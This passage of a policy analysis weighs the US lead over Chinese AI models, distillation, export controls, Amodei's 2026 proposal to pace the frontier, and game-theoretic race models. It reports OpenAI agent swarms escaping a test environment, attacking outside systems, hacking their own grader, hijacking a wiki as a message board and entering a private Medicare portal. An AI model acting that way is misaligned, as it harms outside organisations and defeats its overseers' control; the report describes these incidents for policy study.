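The ECI estimate is probably the better guide to general capability, because the index covers more kinds of tests and accounts for their difficulty. K3's estimated score is 155.5, with a range of 154 to 158, but scaling01 calculated it from early results on a few benchmarks, so it could still change.

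Claude Mythos Preview is a harder comparison for K3, because Anthropic had launched it 100 days earlier and given access to only a limited group of users. Epoch AI hadn't scored it, but scaling01 converted Anthropic's own version of the index and got about 161, which puts Mythos Preview 5.5 points ahead of K3. Moonshot's models have been improving by 13.8 points a year, so Moonshot would need almost five more months to close that gap. Adding the 100 days gives a lag of about eight months behind Mythos Preview.

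scaling01 estimates that Moonshot will reach this level in late December 2026, based on the company's own trend line. The trend for all Chinese models gives March 2027. The analysts who expected a Chinese model as good as Fable in early 2027 may therefore be right, despite the excitement in July.

### The gap in autumn 2026

The American frontier moved quickly after July. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was 18.5 points above K3's estimated score. At 14 points a year, that gap would be almost 16 months of progress. But American models had passed K3's level only in February or March, so if K3 was still the best Chinese model in November, China was eight to nine months behind by that measure.

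This lag is an upper limit, because any better Chinese model released after K3 would shorten it. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and says it performs as well as models three or four times its size. The scores also aren't perfectly comparable, because Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results come in, which can move a model's score by a couple of points. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) similarly warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

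China Daily reported a 3% gap only a month before Fable 5.2. Even if that figure was accurate in October, it would have been a poor guide to how long an American pause could safely last.

### Why Chinese models aren't further behind

Chinese models would probably be further behind if compute were all that mattered. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about an eleventh of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. At the average rate of efficiency gains, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 15 months behind. But K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release.

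Access to foreign chips can't explain this, because the estimate counts Moonshot's operations wherever it ran them. Distillation and better research are more likely explanations. Foreign chips do let Chinese companies train larger models and run more experiments than export controls would otherwise allow.

If American companies paused to work on safety, their lead would last longer if Chinese companies mainly copy American models, because the Chinese companies would then slow down too. Companies that rely on their own research mostly wouldn't.

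### Distillation

In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A US official said Washington believes distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed, according to the Reuters story *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling distillation one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

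When American officials raised distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said it was a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no specific promises. Distillation is legal and common elsewhere, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from universities to industry. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University collected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used those to improve one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer said a company with little compute can pay for an expensive American answer once and reuse it repeatedly.

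These documents show that the practice is widespread, but the examples involve fairly small Chinese models and older American ones. They don't show how much a model like K3 depends on distillation. Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, and K3 was almost certainly already in training when Fable 5 came out. Fable 5's answers could have helped with the last stage of training but not much with the earlier ones.

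The most direct evidence is a delay at Z.ai. The company planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but it ran late partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is only one anonymous source, who may not know all the reasons for the delay. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) says that Moonshot responded to similar restrictions by copying other models after OpenAI and Anthropic had shut it out. Moonshot evidently finds distillation worth the effort, but the gain could still be fairly small.

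### Chips abroad

KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) summarises reporting by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3. If so, the best Chinese model of the summer depended on chips that Moonshot couldn't legally have imported.

The Commerce Department's new rule, which took effect on 19 November, should make this much harder. A data center outside the United States now needs a licence to receive American chips if it offers companies from China or other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. That many chips could still train DeepSeek's V3 in about five months, but K3 has four times as many parameters, and Moonshot would also need chips for experiments.

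Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, The Business Times reports. In that case, Kimi K4 would come out around the middle of 2027. Data centers in Asia have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% in the weeks after the end of October. The drop could have other causes, but it is what you would expect if Chinese companies had been renting a lot of chips and had to stop.

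There is less evidence about smuggling. The servers in the Supermicro case would supply enough chips for a large training run. But nobody has publicly traced a leading 2026 model to smuggled chips, so it is hard to say how much smuggling shortens the gap.

### Chinese research

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. In the first seven months of 2026, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all released models that were among China's best. Most of these Chinese companies publish their models, so one company's progress also helps the others.

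Chinese developers have also made technical progress that they couldn't have copied from another model's answers. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's technical description of its model, says the network has 896 specialised parts and uses 16 of them, plus two shared ones, for each token. Claude's answers would not have revealed how to design or train this network. K3 also matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which is especially useful to a company short of chips. V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, though it was up to 41% more expensive on the others.

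Distillation may still play a large role, since a company can design its own network and train it partly on answers from American models. If all the leading Chinese companies rely on distillation, having more of them doesn't prove that they could manage without American models.

### Which evidence could separate the causes

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the US government and American AI companies restricting Chinese companies' access to chips and distillation at the same time. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, it may be hard to tell which restriction was responsible. Comparing companies that the restrictions affect differently would help. If a company that has enough chips in China but can't distill keeps up, distillation probably wasn't essential. If a company that can still distill but has lost its foreign chips falls behind, compute is the more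 likely reason.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results at hacking. This is plausible because American companies block many requests for hacking help, which leaves fewer answers for Chinese companies to copy. But GLM-5.2 trailed by less in cybersecurity than it did overall, while this explanation implies that it should have trailed by more. To test the explanation, researchers would need to compare several Chinese models on private tests, both in subjects where American models answer freely and in subjects where they refuse.

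A controlled experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could train two copies of one open-weight base model with the same amount of compute, one with answers from American models and one without, then give both the same private tests. This would measure how much distillation helps in the last stage of training, but not how much distillation Moonshot or Z.ai used. Only their own training records could settle that, though American companies' account logs could at least show how many answers Chinese developers collected.

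Unreleased models might provide the best evidence of whether Chinese companies depend on distilling American models. If American companies keep their strongest models for internal use, Chinese companies won't be able to distill them. A Chinese company that still reached the same level within the usual eight or nine months would show that it didn't need those models' outputs. If Chinese progress stalled at the level of the best public American models, that would suggest Chinese companies did depend on distillation, provided they hadn't also lost many of their chips.

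## The autumn 2026 proposal to slow the frontier

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole AI industry to slow down. He proposed pacing, or limiting how fast frontier models improve without stopping development. He thought this could give researchers an extra year or two for alignment before models became dangerously capable. He also thought American companies could do it without giving up their models' lead over Chinese ones, which was probably less than nine months at the time.

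### Why Amodei wanted to slow down

Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building the next models. He was also alarmed by an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The attacks had nothing to do with the agents' task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system that was grading it.

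The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could hijack enough computers to take over the whole internet. He thought a takeover could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

He thinks a pause in 2023, when some people first called for one, would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. He compares studying alignment on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. His view resembles Stein-Perlman's argument that a month of delay is worth more when models are close to being dangerous.

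An extra year or two may not be enough, though. Four days before the essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that the company was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one (quoted in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

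### The three steps

Amodei's first step is to let outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Parekh (2026) explains in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the evaluators could examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. They could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, except for redactions for reasons such as security and confidentiality.

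The second step is for companies in democratic countries to slow down together, preferably because a law requires it. Amodei favours checkpoints tied to what a model can do. A model that could break out of common test environments, for example, would need certified alignment properties before its developer released it. He thinks companies could get around limits on training compute or on using AI for AI research more easily than they could get around these checkpoints.

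The third step is coordination with China. According to Parekh, Amodei considers four possible agreements:

| Possible agreement | Amodei's view |
|---|---|
| Ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Feasible |
| Testing before release through a global standards body | Hard to enforce |
| Speed limit on AI improving itself, modelled on the SALT nuclear arms talks | Just on the edge of possible |
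| Full pause | Unlikely any time soon |

Amodei doesn't insist on this order, so American companies could begin pacing before China agreed to anything. How long they could continue would then depend on their lead.

### How much time the lead allows

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei himself says that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more, China could pull ahead, and Amodei fears it would then take the alignment risks that American companies had avoided. Even if nothing went wrong, China might be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

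If China continues at full speed, each month that American companies delay reaching a given level of capability shortens their lead by one month. A delay of one to two years would therefore use up a lead of 12 to 24 months, the range that Anthropic had hoped the United States could reach by 2028.

In November the lead was probably too short for the proposed slowdown. Chinese models were at most eight or nine months behind, measured from when American models had passed the same level. The time they would need to catch up may have been longer. If Moonshot kept improving at its usual 13.8 points a year on Epoch AI's index, it would go from Kimi K3's estimated 155.5 to Claude Fable 5.2's 174 in about 16 months, getting there in November 2027, a year after Fable 5.2 came out. So American companies might just be able to take one extra year, but they would have no lead left at the end of it.

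Amodei therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible over three to five years. He asks the government to stop selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling, remote access to chips, distillation and the theft of model weights. He described the same idea to ChinaTalk in early 2025, when he imagined spending six months of a two-year lead on safety. But chip controls take time to have much effect, and he now thinks a dangerous swarm could be possible within a year.

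The government's support for his policy has been uneven. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, and Amodei cites Bessent on this danger. But on 20 November, four days after the Commerce Department announced its rule on overseas data centers, Bessent said the United States didn't need further restrictions on selling older Nvidia chips to China (Associated Press, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

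### Rivals agree, governments don't

Several of Amodei's competitors supported him within hours. Mok reproduces a timeline in which Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman agreed at lunchtime that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and that evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay's direction was correct but the details needed work. Parekh adds Microsoft's Satya Nadella to the supporters. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the AI chips, had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier.

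The companies hadn't agreed on any rules. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) point out that the companies would first have to decide what counts as paced development and how to check it. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies had signed a statement calling for tools to do this, but Singer says the science of verification is still young. Leicht thinks the government would also have to remove legal barriers to cooperation and make the rules binding, because the world could face almost as much risk if one major company refused to slow down.

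President Trump first responded by calling the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*. Leavy (2026) took Trump's side in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. European governments said that halting AI wasn't an option.

The administration was open to some kinds of restriction. In June it had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days. Later in September it set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and it signed a voluntary accord with AI companies. Amodei writes that the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. None of these measures limits how fast a company can develop AI.

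China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering". Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, one of three Chinese researchers interviewed by the state newspaper Global Times, objected that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

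Xiang has a point. Amodei needs the controls so that the United States can slow down alone, but they also make China less willing to slow down with it. Simon Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China won't accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. Singer is more hopeful and thinks China's position could change if its companies see similar dangers in their own models.

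Bauschard thinks Amodei never makes clear what a lead in AI consists of. One country could have the best model while the other has more robots and factories, and having a model that scores higher on tests doesn't give a country the capacity to build drones. Bauschard would rather ask what one side's AI could do that the other side couldn't defend against. That is a better question for military planners, but it makes pacing harder to plan because the answer couldn't be expressed as a number of months.

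### What the second essay added

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay with five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess their models' risks and accept testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve AI and how fast the frontier as a whole can advance. Amodei still rejects stopping development, which he considers neither possible nor desirable.

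According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers worries about China by saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also backs three export-control bills. Mowshowitz agrees with him on all of this.

The speed limit would be a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a post about the second essay, that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

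In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is appalled that Anthropic has offered so little. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants to stop the car. He had taken the first essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h, but after reading the second he thought 85 km/h would have been more accurate.

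A 14-day wait delays research by much less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose each new model lets them work 25% faster than the last. In 14 days with the old model, they would do 11.2 days' worth of work with the new one, so they lose 2.8 days. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, they would lose 12 to 18 days. Häggström considers a case in which superintelligence is six generations of Claude away. Over six generations, Anthropic's rule would delay research by about 17 days and the proposed law by about two and a half to three and a half months. The delay would be longer if each model sped up research more, which is when a speed limit would matter most.

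Even the stricter version falls well short of an extra year. The rest would have to come from Amodei's fifth principle, pacing the frontier as a whole.

Lifland doubts the United States could make the risk very small on its own, even with a stronger law. He thinks doing so would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and would therefore probably need an international agreement. He doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help.

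### Forethought's case that America can afford it

Parrack (2026), of Forethought, an organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. The American lead looks too short for what Amodei wants when measured in months, but Parrack argues that months are the wrong measure. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running AI research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute companies spend on it, while continuing to deploy AI.

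Parrack thinks pacing might lose no time, because racing causes accidents that lead to delays. In 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Its agents also took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a non-public Australian Medicare portal. The company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

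This works only for mild pacing. If a company loses two months a year to accidents, it averages 83% of full speed. It could slow to 83% and lose no progress, if doing so prevented all the accidents. If it slowed to 50%, it would still fall behind.

Pacing would also give companies time to protect their models. Parrack considers the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the weights, copy the methods or distill the outputs. Leading companies aren't on course to keep out a determined government and would probably need help.

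The main argument, though, is about how much extra compute speeds up research. A company with more chips can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. But some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, so doubling the chips doesn't double the speed. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research roughly 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally good AI.

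That is close to the square root of 3.5. If the same relationship holds for other amounts of compute, the American company could choose between the following options:

| Share of its compute spent on capabilities | Research speed compared with the Chinese company | Share left for safety and security |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9 times | None |
| 57% | 1.4 times | 43% |
| 29% | The same | 71% |

The middle row is Parrack's example of spending twice as much as China on research. The American company could put more than 40% of its compute into safety and security and still extend its lead. In the formula L + T(p − f), p would be 1.4 and f would be 1, so a 6-month lead would grow to about 8.4 months over six months.

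Parrack's other argument doesn't depend on faster research. Even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies as China, in companies and if necessary in the military. That would be enough to run several AI defenders for every AI attacker.

The ratio would be even higher if China put half of its compute into research. If China has 1 unit of compute and America has 9, America could match China's research with 0.5 and have 8.5 left for deployment, 17 times China's 0.5. But this counts only one American research effort. If four American companies each spent 0.5 on research, America would have 7 left for deployment, and the ratio would still be 14.

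RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had made a similar point. In its comparison, the United States then had 77% of the compute and China had 12%, but American companies used only a fraction of theirs to train frontier models. The rest let the United States deploy AI widely, try more approaches and support several leading companies at once.

Having more copies helps less against some of the dangers that pacing is supposed to reduce. If the AIs are misaligned, having nine times as many would make things worse. More copies also may not make up for lower quality if China has a model that can find weaknesses American models miss.

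### Three ways the advantage could fail

Parrack considers three objections. The first is that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. Parrack's figures suggest that this would hurt but not be disastrous. If the leading American company had a quarter of the national total, it would have 2.25 units of compute to China's 1. By the square-root rule, its research would be 1.5 times as fast as China's, instead of 1.9 times. To pool all its compute, China would also have to take every chip away from its customers. If it pooled only half, the American company could match that with 22% of its own compute.

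The second, more serious objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is slowing down. If China tripled its compute relative to America's, the leading American company's 3.5-fold advantage would shrink to less than 1.2-fold, and its research would be only about 8% faster. Pacing in Parrack's sense wouldn't itself shrink the compute advantage, because America could keep buying chips. If the controls hold, time should help America. An older report by CNAS, a Washington think tank, argued that countries cut off from better chips fall further behind as hardware improves.

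The third objection is that the United States might misjudge its lead and let China get ahead by accident. A company that does research 1.9 times as fast as its rival gains 0.9 months on it every month, so it could make up a three-month deficit in a little over three months. American companies could also learn from Chinese models, most of which are open-weight. But the United States would have to notice that it was behind, which is hard if China's best model is unreleased. If a few months' lead at the critical point were decisive, the United States would also catch up too late.

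### Whether compute can replace a lead in time

At a sixfold annual fall in the compute needed for a given capability, the estimates of America's advantage imply the following lags:

| Comparison | American advantage | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, national totals, May 2025 | 6.4 times | 12 months |
| Parrack, national totals, October 2026 | 9 times | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, two very large data centers, November 2026 | 14 times | 18 months |
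| Parrack, leading company in each country | 3.5 times | 8 months |

Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest, but Epoch AI found that it has only about 7% as much computing capacity as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

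The first three rows imply a longer lag than anyone measured in late 2026. The comparison between companies fits the measured lags much better, which makes sense because a company trains its models with its own chips. The match could partly be luck, since Kimi K2.5 came much closer to GPT-5 than would be expected from Moonshot's compute.

If the company comparison is right, the American lead in months comes mostly from the compute advantage, so planners shouldn't count the two as separate reserves. But American companies would still have the chips after they had used up their lead. The chips would help them get ahead again and would let the country run more AI in the meantime. So a compute advantage makes it less dangerous to spend a lead, but it doesn't keep China's models from catching up during the delay.

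Kaplan writes in his December post that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. This weakens the case for compute less than it seems to, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and he also calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His finding makes it more important whether those algorithms stay secret.

Suppose an advance takes the leading American company six months, and a Chinese company with equally good AI would need 1.9 times as long to make it independently. The Chinese company can save time by copying research instead of doing it itself.

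| Share of the research it can skip | Time it needs | Effect on its lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11½ months | 5½ months longer |
| 25% | 8½ months | 2½ months longer |
| 50% | Just under 6 months | Almost no change |
| 75% | 3 months | 3 months shorter |

The Chinese company keeps up if it can skip just under half of the work. Chinese companies may have done roughly this in the past. If they had copied nothing and American research had been 1.9 times as fast, the gap should have grown steadily from 2023. Instead it fluctuated around an average of seven months. Alternatively, compute may have given American companies less of an advantage than Parrack thinks.

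### Whether automated research widens the lead

AIs that do research could make a compute advantage more valuable, because a company with more chips can run more of these AIs. The leader's AIs are also better at research, which is why OpenBrain speeds up faster than DeepCent in *AI 2027*. But followers get AIs that do research too, and Kimi K3 already matched Claude Fable 5 at writing low-level code for AI chips.

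Limited evidence from 2026 suggests that automation may be widening the lead over China. Anthropic's best public score rose 11.5 points in the five months from June to November, about twice the frontier's usual rate, which is consistent with METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. Moonshot's trend was 13.8 points a year. If both rates continued, the gap would grow by about 14 points a year. However, Anthropic's figure comes from only two models, and a single strong Chinese release could change this estimate.

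OpenAI roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2 within eight days, so the gains didn't stay with one American company. OpenAI was probably automating its own research at the same time. Automation might therefore help America widen its lead over China without giving any American company enough of a lead to slow down alone.

Secrecy could make a large difference to the American lead, since Chinese companies can't distill AI systems that do research if American companies keep those systems internal. Theft would shrink the lead, because a stolen model could start doing research as soon as the thief had enough chips to run it.

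### Whether any slowdown helps China

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the United States can adopt safety rules without losing the race. Scott Alexander estimates that America has ten times as much compute as China and that this gives it a lead of about one to two years.

Ordinary rules would use up very little of that lead. Suppose testing and paperwork took 5% of a company's compute. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, this would set the company back by about ten days. A rule that took 1% would set it back by about two. Critics who say that any safety law would let China win would have to explain why a few days matter so much, or show that the real burden is far greater.

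Their objection is stronger against Amodei's extra year or two, which is supposed to delay American models by much more than ten days. Leavy and Trump are right that this delay would help China relative to the United States if China carried on at full speed, but China might not be able to. *America First* suggests that if the United States paced its own models, foreign open models might slow down too, because they depend on American progress. The post calls this speculation. If it is correct, the United States could slow down alone and keep most of its lead.

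## What happens when there is no lead to spend

Spending a lead only works if the leader can slow down and still finish first. If the gap is too small, each developer has to decide how careful to be while competing with a close rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) represents this decision in a simple mathematical model, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

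### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

| Outcome | What it is worth to a team |
|---|---|
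| The team builds a safe AI | 1 |
| A rival builds a safe AI | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

When enmity (e) is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, each team sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − D. It would cut no more than it had to, so winning is worth almost s − D to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The follower therefore undercuts the leader if:

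s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e

So the leader can't be safer than D/e without losing the race. If D/e is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without the intermediate steps.

| Capability lead D | Enmity e | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0 | Anything above 0 | 0 | 100% |

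In the first row, the follower gets 0.3 whether it undercuts or not. If the leader raised its safety to 0.8, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it would get by losing.

When the teams are level, each can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so they undercut each other until neither takes any precautions and both end up with nothing. They could avoid this if one team credibly committed to complete safety whatever happened. Its rival would then win with a safety level just below 1, and at e = 0.5 the winner would get almost 1 and the loser almost 0.5. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful project that was close to success would work roughly this way.

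D is the lead as a share of the time a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. Suppose, as Yudkowsky once suggested, that a careful project takes up to two years longer than a careless one. An eight-month lead over China would then give a D of about 0.33, and at e = 0.5 the leader's safety level could be 0.67. Anthropic's lead of at most eight days over OpenAI in November 2026 would give a D of about 0.01, which allows a safety level of only 0.02. If full safety took only one extra month, however, an eight-month lead would be more than enough to achieve it.

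### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average risk when chance decides how capable each team is. Their formulas give these chances of disaster if every capability from 0 to 2 is equally likely:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
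| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so does knowledge of rivals' progress, because a team that knows a rival is close can see that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

Extra teams can reduce the risk, however, if each team knows only its own capability and capabilities vary a lot. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With capabilities from 0 to 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Ding cited this kind of result against Anthropic's plan, but the effect is small here.

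### Models in which level rivals can hold back

In the 2013 model, teams choose their safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. Once the best AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits.

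Suppose the risk is a constant h per year whenever AI is ahead of safety research, and profits grow at a rate k when both firms race. Two level firms then do better by both moving at the speed of safety research than by both racing if:

h > (1 − g)k

If profits would grow by 20% a year and safety research moves at half its top speed, the firms are better off pacing together once racing carries a risk above 10% a year. This holds even if no firm has a lead and each cares only about its own shareholders.

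Firms that would prefer to pace together may still race. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when risk is low and isn't stable when risk is high. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, so a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but even very fast research doesn't rule out a race.

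Their model also reverses the result about information. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, a cheating firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by cheating. When a race consists of a single decision, information only helps a team calculate how much safety to cut, but in a longer race it also lets the team see when its rival has cheated. AI companies revise their plans all the time, so the longer race is the better comparison, and Amodei's outside evaluators would probably make a race less likely.

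Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply a similar idea to countries. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe can be worse than losing to a rival. They find four possible situations:

- Both countries pause because they consider a catastrophe bad enough.
- Both race because each fears the other's victory more. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
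- Both would like to pause together, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- The leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it.

American critics of a slowdown fear the last of these. Pausing becomes more attractive if winning brings a smaller advantage, or if neither country is sure that superintelligence is possible.

Real people may also take more risks when they are behind, as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found. In the experiment's game, if both players must pick one policy and stick to it, carelessness by both is the only stable result when the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52%. Between that level and 92%, caution by both is also stable, and above 92% it is the only stable result. If real developers behave like the players, a leader has to worry about its follower's precautions as well as its own.

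### How well the models fit AI

The original model describes some of the present situation well. A few developers are very close together, and all of them would suffer if someone lost control of a very powerful AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster hits every firm equally. Smaller accidents don't affect every firm equally. OpenAI's accidents in 2026 delayed its own work, which gave it a selfish reason to be more careful.

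The assumption of a single winner fits the current AI industry less well. OpenAI matched Anthropic's best public model within eight days, and both companies kept selling their products. A company that comes second this month can come first the next, so it has less reason to risk everything on one model. That would change if automated research turned a brief lead into a permanent one.

The model also treats the lead as fixed, and the D/e formula assumes that both teams know how big it is. In reality, followers copy, new releases change who is ahead, and nobody outside a company can see its best internal AI. Cutting safety also doesn't always make a company faster, because accidents can slow it down. Enmity varies too, since Anthropic would probably mind Google succeeding much less than the US government would mind China succeeding.

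### Losing a lead overnight

Distillation wears a lead down gradually, but theft can end it at once. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher, who work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect that on the current path, American companies will develop advanced AI before they can secure it against foreign governments, and that rivals will steal it.

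Suppose a leader is eight months ahead and stops for six months, and the follower steals the leader's best model halfway through the pause. The table is based on the assumption that the follower works at full speed and can use the stolen model immediately.

| What happens | Lead after 3 months | Lead after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 5 months | 2 months |
| Theft, and the leader stays stopped | 0 | 3 months behind |
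| Theft, and the leader restarts at once | 0 | 0 |

The leader had planned to keep two months in reserve, but the theft eliminates the reserve too. In practice, the thief would need some time and a lot of chips to run the model, and couldn't learn from the weights alone how to train a better one. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent steals OpenBrain's best model in February and is two months behind again by August.

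A leader may not notice that its model has been stolen. It could carry on with its safety work, believing it still had a five-month lead, while its rival was already using the same model to do research.

A rival can also end a lead by publishing an equally good open-weight model. Everyone notices the release, and the leader can study the model. But every group with enough chips can use it too, and Barnett and Scher warn that a pause becomes harder to organise as more groups become able to do frontier research.

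A leader that has already slowed down still has several options:

- It can restart. If it is an American company with a Chinese rival, it still has more chips, which should help it get ahead again.
- It can keep its next model on hold. Withholding the current model no longer protects the public much, but building a more dangerous one would still add to the risk.
- It can share its safety work. After a theft, the rival has the very model that the leader has been studying, so the leader's findings should apply directly.
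- It can ask its government to respond. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit in advance to measures such as sanctions if a country steals model weights, and calls the lack of such a strategy a significant gap. Sanctions might deter a theft, but they can't undo one.

Once its lead is gone, the leader can't finish a long pause alone without falling behind. Barnett and Scher think an American pause could be enough for a short time if the United States had a large lead, but that with a small lead or none, the pause would have to include China. A theft could reduce a large lead to a small one or none in a day, and leave the two governments to negotiate an agreement just after they had become much more hostile to each other.

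### Racing on

The simplest response is to keep going as fast as possible, which Aschenbrenner expects the United States to do if its lead is only two months. This could turn out well if alignment is easy enough to do at full speed and the rival neither wins nor attacks.

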